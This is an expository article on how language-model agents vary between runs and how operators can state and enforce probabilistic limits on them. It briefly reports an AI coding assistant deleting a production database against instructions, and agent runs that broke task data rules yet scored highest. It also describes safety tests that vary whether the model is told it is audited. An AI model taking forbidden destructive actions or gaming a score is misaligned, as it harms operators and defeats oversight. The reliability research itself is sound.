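# Controlling language-model agents whose behaviour varies between runs

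## Why the same agent behaves differently from run to run

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads the situation, chooses an action such as a tool call (a request to search a file, run a program or send an email), sees the result and continues. One complete attempt at a task is a run, and each pass through the loop is a step. An agent may act differently each time it receives the same task, which makes it hard to guarantee that it will stay within limits. Engineers have long used control theory to handle this kind of problem, keeping aircraft and power grids within limits while outside forces push on them, and researchers have begun to apply its methods to agents.

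In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave an agent built on the open model Qwen3-32B the same programming job twice, with deliberate randomness switched off both times. The job was to make one class in Django, a framework for building websites, work with Python's standard way of looping over items. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). At token 94, one run continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other with a plan to "check the Django source code". The first plan led to a search of a single file, and that run put its new code in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second plan led to a search of the whole directory, and that run found the right place and succeeded.

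In the 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected on 500 programming tasks, two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. Newer models vary less, but still vary. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built on three frontier models examined identical simulated data for signs of predictable financial returns. Each agent's three runs all reached the same conclusion for 70 to 85% of the samples, compared with 15 to 45% for Qwen3-32B. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts late flights. Repeated runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 on the accuracy scale, which is larger than the whole spread between the six pairings' averages (0.0095).

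### From probabilities to text

A language model does not write text directly. From the text so far it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes a new set of scores. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling. The temperature, $T$, sets how concentrated the probabilities are on the most likely token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at 0.5. At 2, the highest probability drops to 0.47. As the temperature approaches zero, the highest probability approaches 1, so engineers use "temperature 0" to mean that the software always picks the most likely token, which is also called greedy decoding.

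Two further settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. In the example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a top-p of 0.5 keeps only A and B.

A process is stochastic if it draws its outputs from a probability distribution, and deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. In theory, sampling is stochastic and greedy decoding is deterministic, but operators cannot always choose between them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already rejected any sampling setting other than the default, according to *Reasoning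 effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026). Agents built on these models therefore have to use sampling.

### Where the rest of the variation comes from

The Django agent used greedy decoding, but its runs still diverged. The usual reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates the rounding with a machine that keeps three digits, where 1230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1250. On ordinary hardware, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

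*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the change in order between runs to the scheduling of the many parallel threads on a graphics chip. Thinking Machines Lab disagreed, citing a test in which it multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on such a chip and got the same bits every time. Its own explanation is that a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the chip splits up its sums. The server would return the same answers if it received the same set of requests again, but users can't see or repeat one another's requests, so each user sees the answers vary. I think the matrix test shows little about chips and libraries in general, but the batch explanation has held up. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also traces the variation to batching, and calls the cause numerical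 rather than stochastic.

These rounding errors are tiny and usually don't change which token is most likely, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". If the model assigns a probability of 0.500 to "eggs" and 0.499 to "butter", greedy decoding picks "eggs". If a different order of additions shifts a thousandth of the probability from "eggs" to "butter", greedy decoding picks "butter" instead. Because the model computes every later token from the text so far, that choice affects the rest of the recipe. Yuan and colleagues observed a real case. In one run the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

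Greedy decoding is in one respect more fragile than sampling. At a near tie, a shift of 0.001 in probability changes the greedy choice of word every time, but changes a sampled choice only about once in a thousand draws. When Yuan and colleagues ran one small reasoning model with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, its score on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The contest has only 30 problems, so each changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. Engineers can remove the effect of batch size with batch-invariant computation, which keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size.

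Tools add variation that doesn't come from the model. A web search returns different pages a day later, a program times out on a busy machine, and a second run may find the email that the first run sent. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) removed this source of variation by using ten simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request. Six models attempted each of 19 office-type tasks ten times. The runs still differed, so the difference had to come from the models and the servers behind them.

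An agent's behaviour can also change when a provider updates the model or its servers without changing the model's name. OpenAI describes the output it returns for a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draws) as "mostly deterministic", and supplies a fingerprint that changes when the company alters its serving configuration. Cohere warns that updates may invalidate a seed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent and the name of every model, but could not fix the builds, load and routing behind them. Unlike a sampling draw, an update affects every later run, so earlier measurements may no longer describe the system.

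### Three kinds of sameness

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "the same behaviour". Bitwise determinism means that the output is identical down to the last bit. Distributional reproducibility means that single outputs may differ but their distribution stays the same. For example, an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs this week succeeds in about 80% next week. Semantic stability means that the meaning or the task's outcome stays the same, even if the wording changes.

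In Yagubyan's runs, the agents' final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. The sequence of tools was much more consistent, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 means every run used the same tools in the same order. The details the agents passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates, scored 0.69. Only the tool sequence was strongly linked to success. Agents completed 90.2% of attempts correctly where the sequence was steady and 61.2% where it was not. Differences in the details showed no significant link to failure. The tasks were short, most needing one to three tool calls, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to an agent that works for a day.

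An agent's outcomes can vary widely between runs even when their probability distribution stays the same. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Both scores could have come from the same distribution. A stable distribution lets a statistician estimate the failure rate, but the employee waiting for the reimbursement depends on the result of a single run.

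### The agent loop in control terms

Control theory describes a system by what it is, what someone can do to it and what else happens to it. In symbols,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the input, $w_t$ the disturbance, and $f$ the dynamics, the rule that produces the next state. The state is the information that determines how the system will respond to the next input, exactly or in probability. An observer usually sees only part of it, through the output.

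| Term | Car on cruise control | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Speed and gear | The text so far, plus files, databases and anything else that affects later steps |
| Input | Throttle setting | Instructions, permissions and messages from the operator |
| Output | Speedometer reading | Tool calls and answers |
| Disturbance | Hills and wind | Sampling draws, rounding, unexpected tool results, model updates |
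| Feedback | Measured speed sets the next throttle position | A failed test goes back to the agent as a message |

Feedback means measuring what a system did and using the measurement to choose the next input. Control is closed-loop if it uses feedback and open-loop if it doesn't, as when an operator writes a prompt in advance and hopes it suits whatever happens. An agent has its own feedback loop because it reads the results of its tool calls, but the operator's control can still be open-loop if nothing outside the agent checks its work. In the Django case, an operator using closed-loop control would have had a program test the edited file, detect the broken syntax and send the error back to the agent before accepting the work.

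Random disturbances are routine in this field. An autopilot does not need to know the next gust of wind. Its designers need a limit on how strong gusts get, or a probability distribution for them, and they design for that. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems in which a language model supervises a conventional controller, and they find that much of the existing mathematics still applies. They treat a slow response as a delay, a failed request as a lost message, and a false answer as a disturbance $\delta$ that satisfies

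$$P(\lVert\delta\rVert > \varepsilon) \le \beta(\varepsilon)$$

The probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\beta(\varepsilon)$. If that holds, and the conventional controller can tolerate errors of that size, the whole system stays near its target. Du and Chan offer this as a template rather than a theorem, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

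The template works best when the model's output is a number, such as a target speed, because the size of an error is then meaningful. It is harder to apply to text. *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs* points out that the state of a language model is a string of separate tokens that grows with every step, whereas a textbook system has a fixed set of continuously varying quantities. Nothing lies halfway between "eggs" and "butter", and a small change in the state can have a large effect, as when one wrong character in a command deletes the wrong folder.

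A second difficulty is that operators of a hosted model have no equations for its dynamics, whereas engineers can derive an aircraft's from physics and check them in a wind tunnel. Operators often have no access to the model's internals either, so they must learn from experiments how it responds, including which outputs the allowed prompts can produce (the reachable set).

Goals are also hard to measure, and an agent's score may be a poor proxy for what its user wants. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's repeated flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, and seven of those ten had the highest scores in the experiment. A controller that used the score as its only feedback would have steered towards the rule-breaking runs.

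### Random, unpredictable and unsafe

Randomness, unpredictability and lack of safety are different properties, though they are easily confused. A casino can predict its yearly roulette takings quite well even though each spin is random. A model server can be deterministic and still unpredictable to its users, because they cannot see the other requests in the batch. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) rates agents separately on consistency across identical runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which it defines as keeping harm bounded even when the agent fails.

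An agent can behave the same way in every run and still be wrong each time, for example by always deleting the wrong customer record. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares repeated runs of four models on 200 questions. Overall, more consistent agents were right more often. On the hard questions this reversed, and the scoring marked 52 of the 61 cases in which a model acted consistently as wrong.

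The opposite case is an agent that breaks a stated rule (a violation) with a steady probability of 1 in 10,000 per run. Its behaviour is random, but its operator can calculate that 1,000 independent runs have about a 9.5% chance of producing at least one violation. That risk is probably acceptable if the violation is a badly formatted invoice, but probably not if it is an irreversible payment to a stranger.

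## Stating what must stay bounded, for how long and how surely

An operator cannot test the request "the agent must not overspend", because it leaves open what counts as overspending, over what time, and how often the operator would tolerate it. A testable statement fixes five things. For an agent that buys office supplies with a company card, they could be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Forbidden event | The day's payments add up to more than $500 |
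| Period | One working day, up to 1,000 steps |
| Operating conditions | A fixed model version, approved suppliers, nobody else using the card |
| Permitted probability | At most 1 day in 1,000 |
| Worst permitted loss | $2,000 on any day |

The forbidden event should be detectable from a record outside the agent, here the bank's list of payments, because the agent's own account of its spending may be wrong on exactly the days when the event occurs.

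The operating conditions for a guarantee are easy to forget. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) call these conditions the operational design domain, a term from automated driving, and treat every guarantee as void outside it. In their example, a caregiver sends a robot to three rooms, but a clinical procedure has closed one of them, so the system must block that part of the plan. A model update or an unfamiliar supplier would also void the guarantee for the purchasing agent.

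The permitted probability of failure depends partly on whether a person checks the agent's work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the example of an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks. Such an agent may be a useful assistant if a person approves each output, but unacceptable if its outputs take effect without approval.

### Four strengths of guarantee

Let $S$ be the set of states that the rule permits, $H$ the number of steps in the period and $L$ the total loss over the period. From strongest to weakest, an operator can ask for a limit in four forms:

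| Form | Formula |
|---|---|
| On every run | $x_t \in S$ for all $t \le H$, whatever the model outputs and whatever disturbance the operating conditions allow |
| With probability one | $P(x_t \in S \text{ for all } t \le H) = 1$ |
| With probability at least $1-\delta$ | $P(x_t \in S \text{ for all } t \le H) \ge 1-\delta$ |
| On average | $\mathbb{E}[L] \le d$ |

A prepaid card that holds $500 meets the strongest form of the requirement, provided that the agent cannot reach another source of money. Once the $500 is spent, the bank declines any further payment, whatever the model writes.

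"On every run" and "with probability one" differ when the period has no end. Suppose the agent must eventually submit its order and has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so at each step. The probability that it has not submitted after $n$ steps is $0.9^n$, which shrinks towards zero, so it submits with probability one. But a run in which it never submits is still possible, so the rule does not hold on every run unless the operator adds a step limit.

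Over a fixed number of steps, the two forms differ only for outputs whose probability is exactly zero, such as tokens that top-k has removed. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero at any temperature above zero. Without a setting that removes tokens, a sampled model therefore has some chance of writing any tool call that its vocabulary can spell. If the rule forbids one of those calls, the model cannot meet either of the two strongest forms unless something else blocks the call.

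An agent that exceeds $500 on 1 day in 10,000 meets the example's limit of 1 in 1,000, but not the stricter requirement of staying within $500 with probability one. Bensalem and colleagues use "guarantee" in the weaker sense, to mean a bound on a probability rather than a deterministic proof. Behavioural contracts, covered in a later section, state such a bound over a window of steps and give a confidence level for it.

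A limit on the average is weaker still. An agent that spends $400 a day for 99 days and $5,000 on the hundredth averages $446 a day. This meets an average limit of $500, but the agent overspends on 1% of days, ten times the permitted rate. An agent could even spend $5,000 on one day in ten and meet the limit, if it spent nothing on the other nine.

A probability bound implies an average bound only if losses have a ceiling. If the loss is at most $\ell$ when the agent keeps the rule and at most $M$ when it breaks it, then

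$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le (1-\delta)\,\ell + \delta M$$

In the purchasing example, this comes to $501.50 a day. Without the $2,000 ceiling, the one bad day in 1,000 could cost any amount, and the average would have no limit.

### From one step to a thousand

Operators usually care about whole runs, while many measurements describe single steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then a run of $H$ steps has no failure with probability $p^H$. At 99.9% per step, 1,000 steps all succeed only about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the longest run that succeeds with probability $s$:

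$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Failure rate per step | Chance of no failure in 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 69 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 693 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 6,931 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 69,314 | 1,005 |

An agent that fails on 1 step in 1,000 has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without a failure, but a 99% chance of completing only 10. To succeed 99% of the time over 1,000 steps, it would need a failure rate near 1 in 100,000 per step. A company that starts 200 such runs a day should still expect about two to fail.

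That last failure rate is sufficient even if the steps are not independent. The probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the steps' failure probabilities (the union bound), so 1,000 steps that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing carry a total risk of at most 1%. The true risk may be much lower if failures cluster. If all 1,000 steps fail together or not at all, the risk for the whole run is 1 in 100,000.

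### The dispute over compounding errors

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that language models which write one token at a time have a fundamental flaw, because every token has some chance of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is $e$ and the errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which falls exponentially as $n$ grows. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". He thought training could reduce errors on the questions people usually ask but could not cover the long tail of unusual ones.

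Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies two further assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, and no error can be repaired. Critics have often disputed the second. One comment under *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, on the forum LessWrong, bases its whole rebuttal on the fact that "inner monologue works", meaning a model can reason in writing and correct itself along the way.

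Miranda instead models the output as a process that moves between on track and off track. If it leaves the track with probability $e$ at each step and returns with probability $r$, the chance of being on track settles at $r/(e+r)$. With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 20%, this chance stays at about 95% however long the output gets. Without recovery, it falls to 0.004% after 1,000 steps. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test on systems where a verifier, such as a proof checker, catches the errors.

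Recovery helps an agent finish its task, but it does much less to keep violations within a limit. An agent can correct a bad search term and still succeed. If it sends a forbidden payment, the violation has already happened, even if the agent notices a step later and asks for the money back. LeCun's no-repair assumption holds by definition for such violations, so the argument then depends on whether the risk is constant and independent from step to step.

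Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that it is neither. They divide an output into $k$ key tokens, which depend on distant context, and $n-k$ others, which the nearby text largely determines:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that puts key tokens at about 9% of natural text. If only those can go wrong, at a rate of 1%, then 1,000 tokens are all correct about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token can go wrong. The chance still decays exponentially with length if the share of key tokens stays fixed. The more optimistic conclusion requires $k$ to grow more slowly than the text, which they hypothesise. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the three quantities together on one benchmark.

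One error can also make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, one word per turn. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. When they planted wrong answers in the history, accuracy on later turns fell further. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

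In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose another mechanism, in which small inaccuracies in attention, the part of the model that weighs earlier tokens, accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their two-parameter formula closely matches the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of repetitive tasks, with some deviations. So LeCun's formula is valid algebra, but its single error rate poorly describes the models that people have tested.

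### Half-lives and longer tasks

The best-known data on agents and task length come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. This length is the agent's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, and that the data did not allow confident estimates at very high success rates such as 95%.

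Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple model fitted these results about as well as METR's own curve. It gives the agent a constant risk of failure (a constant hazard) for each minute that a human would need. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ as the half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes (METR estimated 15) and its predicted 99% horizon is about 51 seconds.

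In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, crediting the change to Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve, $S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$. The hazard is constant if $k=1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k<1$. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. At $k=0.6$, an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of about 6 seconds, compared with 1 minute 44 seconds under the half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer.

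The hazard may not really fall. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each hour on half its tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. About 25% of all runs fail in the first hour, mostly on hard tasks. Easy tasks then make up more of the surviving runs, so only about 17% of those fail in the second hour. The hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within every task.

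METR's repeated runs show that tasks do differ in this way. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were an independent coin toss, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

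Zhao used such repeated runs to look for a falling hazard and found no evidence of one. The estimates for some frontier models suggested a rising hazard, but only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, and it failed. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when it had 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference. These were not agent tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, an operator who measures violations on short runs and scales up the result could underestimate the risk of long runs, even in their first steps.

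None of these curves can support a 99% guarantee. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. The problem has grown as models have improved. METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

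### Limiting the size of the loss

A limit on how often an agent breaks a rule treats all violations alike. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* adds severity by defining risk as a product:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of runs therefore has the same risk as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Few operators would consider these equally bad. The same paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters. The scale also stops at 1, but real losses can keep growing. In one of the paper's examples, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

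Suppose one purchasing agent overspends in 1 run in 100, but a cap on its card keeps the excess to $50. Another overspends in only 1 run in 100,000, but has access to the main account and can lose $1 million. The second agent overspends a thousand times less often, yet its expected loss could be as high as $10 per run, against at most 50 cents for the first. The comparison also depends on how well the operator knows the rates. If the true rates are ten times higher than estimated, the first agent still can't lose more than $50 in a run, while the second is ten times more likely to lose $1 million than the operator thought.

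Very low probabilities are also hard to confirm by testing. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. One agent running continuously would take about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours. By contrast, an operator can check a spending cap in an afternoon by attempting a payment above it.

A cap on losses has to cover the whole period, since a limit of $50 per payment still lets an agent lose $5,000 in 100 payments. Some losses have no natural limit. Once an agent has emailed customer records to a stranger, nobody can limit how many copies the stranger makes, so the operator has to make such an email very unlikely or not give the agent access to the records.

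## Choosing whether to make the model deterministic

Once an operator has stated a limit, one way to meet it might be to remove the variation altogether. If an agent always did the same thing with the same task, a single test would show how it handles that task. Engineers who run a model on their own servers can come close to this:

| Step | Variation it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use greedy decoding, or sample with a fixed seed | Random draws | Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, and some providers don't allow it |
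| Fix the order of additions | The effect of other users' requests | Slower responses |
| Pin the hardware, software and model version | Differences in rounding, and updates | Every upgrade means testing again |
| Record tool results and play them back | Changing web pages, timeouts | Works only for replays, since live tasks need live results |

Greedy decoding and a fixed seed are alternatives. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, makes sampling repeatable. It adds a number $g_i$ to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

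$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right)$$

The software computes each $g_i$ from the seed to imitate random draws from the Gumbel distribution. Draws from that distribution give each token exactly the same probability of being chosen as in ordinary sampling. If the scores are also identical, the same prompt and seed give the same text every time, and a new seed gives a fresh draw. A deterministic model therefore doesn't have to be greedy. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the guide to a similar mode in another server program, uses a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42 in its examples.

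Pinning the chip and software library version matters because fixing the order of additions on one machine does not fix it on another. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a calculation that repeats exactly on one chip may give a different result on another chip or with another version of the same library.

### Eighty answers to one question

The lab also tested how much variation remains with greedy decoding alone. In September 2025 it sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 split further at later tokens.

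Thinking Machines Lab traced the differences to batching and rewrote the calculations to be batch-invariant. Attention is the hardest case. To process a history of 1,000 tokens, the chip splits a long sum into pieces and adds them up in parallel. Standard software picks the number of pieces that will keep the chip busy, for example four pieces of 250, and that number changes with the load. The lab instead fixed the size of the pieces at, for example, 256, so the history always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, and the order of additions stays the same. For matrix multiplication, the lab used one configuration for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than the standard library.

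With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical. The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the server's normal settings. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds. A better attention routine cut this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than normal.

### What determinism costs in 2026

Both SGLang and vLLM now offer deterministic modes based on this work. In September 2025, LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, using an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found much higher costs when they ran larger models on four chips under realistic traffic:

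| System | Time per output token, compared with normal settings |
|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.83 to 10.3 times |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

Xin and colleagues built a system called Detent. Model servers normally choose among several fast routines according to batch size, and two routines can round the same sum differently. Many of these routines are batch-invariant on their own, meaning that each gives a request the same result whatever the batch size, so Xin and colleagues kept them and held constant only the values that determine the choice. Engineers have to tune those values to the expected traffic beforehand. In the same experiments, changing only the load on an ordinary SGLang server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

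*CoRun* (2026) describes another way to keep the fast routines, which is to pad batches so that the calculations always have the same shape. This method achieved 15 to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference, and works best when every request needs a deterministic answer. Throughput can fall when only some requests need one. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto slower routines and cut throughput by 56%. An operator could avoid that by sending such requests to a separate server.

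The deterministic modes also have gaps. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define a system as deterministic if requests with the same prompt and sampler settings, on the same configuration, always get bit-identical scores and the same tokens. They varied the batch, how the server splits a long prompt, whether it processes a passage as part of the prompt or generates it token by token, and whether it reuses stored calculations from an earlier request. Reuse matters for agents because each step usually resends the growing history to the model.

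With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, the deterministic modes of both vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons of every kind. When only the batch changed, one vLLM configuration gave matching scores in 193 of 296 comparisons in deterministic mode, against 70 in normal mode. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, and vLLM's deterministic mode is still in beta. Mismatched scores don't always change the text. Qin and colleagues built their own server, with machine-checked proofs that these variations cannot change the scores. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and it was faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's.

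### The case against determinism

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues reject the aim of making models deterministic. They argue that deterministic inference hides what a model can do, reduces its reasoning to a single path and makes safety tests misleading. Most of their experiments compare one greedy answer with several sampled ones.

To test learning from examples, they gave open models a few labelled reviews and Reddit comments and asked them to classify others by sentiment or sarcasm. For most models, a majority vote of 16 samples scored 8 to 22 percentage points higher than greedy decoding. To test instruction-following, they asked for news summaries that met requirements such as a set length, a style and a list of names to include. To test reasoning, they used two sets of arithmetic problems and one of yes/no questions.

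| Test and model | Greedy | Several samples | How they scored the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3 | 48% | 64% | Best of 8 |
| Summaries, Mixtral-8×22B | 49% | 68% | Best of 8 |
| Summaries, Phi-2 | 30% | 35% | Best of 8 |
| Reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | Correct if any of 16 was right |
| Reasoning, Mixtral-8×7B | 64% | 72% | Correct if any of 16 was right |

These comparisons give the sampled model 8 or 16 attempts and the greedy model one, so they can't separate the benefit of randomness from the benefit of extra attempts. In the summary test, Joshi and colleagues also picked the best of the eight summaries using the same scores they used to judge success. One of those scores relies on a reference summary written by a person, which an operator wouldn't have for a new article. The reasoning test is even more generous, because it requires only one right answer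 in 16 attempts. Random guessing on a yes/no question would achieve that 99.998% of the time.

The reported results are also doubtful. The reasoning results are labelled "simulated" in their caption, and a plot of the classification results still has the label "Placeholder". The largest gains on summaries are 10 to 13 points in the text, but 16 for Llama 3 and 19 for Mixtral-8×22B in the table. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that voting over several samples beats one greedy answer, although it may well do so.

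Most of Joshi and colleagues' argument is about greedy decoding, not determinism. An engineer can draw 16 samples with 16 recorded seeds on a batch-invariant server, take a vote, and repeat the entire procedure bit for bit. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and regression testing (checking that a change hasn't broken something that used to work), but they object to making determinism the default.

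### Do greedy tests hide dangerous outputs?

Joshi and colleagues conclude that greedy tests systematically underestimate the risk of harmful answers, and that the gap widens as models become more capable. They take requests for harmful material from public collections such as HarmBench, and ask either directly or through a story or role-play. They tell the model in one version of each request that a safety team will audit its answer, and in the other that nobody will see it. They compare a single greedy answer with up to 32 samples, and count a failure if any sample is harmful.

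As with failures over many steps, if each draw has probability $q$ of being harmful, at least one of $k$ independent draws is harmful with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. Suppose $q$ is 1% and the model's greedy answer is safe. A greedy test will never find a harmful answer, a single sampled test will find one 1% of the time, and 32 sampled tests will find at least one about 28% of the time. Sampling therefore does little to reveal rare harmful outputs unless the tester draws many times.

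Greedy tests can also overstate the failure rate. If the greedy answer is harmful but has a probability of only 40%, and all the other answers are safe, greedy decoding fails every time, while sampling fails 40% of the time.

Whether a greedy test misleads depends on how the operator will run the agent. If the agent will use sampling, the test measures a different system, and Joshi and colleagues are right to object. If the agent will use greedy decoding on a fully deterministic server, users will never receive the answers that only sampling produces, and the test is exact for the prompts it covers. Many agents fall between these cases because they run at temperature 0 on a server that isn't fully deterministic. The Feynman answers came from such a setup, and a single test would probably have missed the 8 in 1,000 that contained "New York City".

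### One per cent of inputs or one per cent of draws

Suppose two agents pay invoices. The deterministic agent pays the wrong amount on 1% of invoices and always gets the rest right. The stochastic agent has a 1% chance of paying the wrong amount on any invoice. If $q(x)$ is the chance of failing on invoice $x$, then $q(x)$ is always 0 or 1 for the first agent and always 0.01 for the second. Both have the same average failure rate, $\mathbb{E}[q(X)] = 0.01$, but they behave very differently when an invoice comes up again:

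| Situation | Deterministic agent | Stochastic agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 different invoices, one run each | About 100 failures | About 100 failures |
| Replaying one failed invoice | Fails every time | Fails 1 time in 100 |
| Retrying each failed invoice once | About 100 still fail | About 1 still fails |
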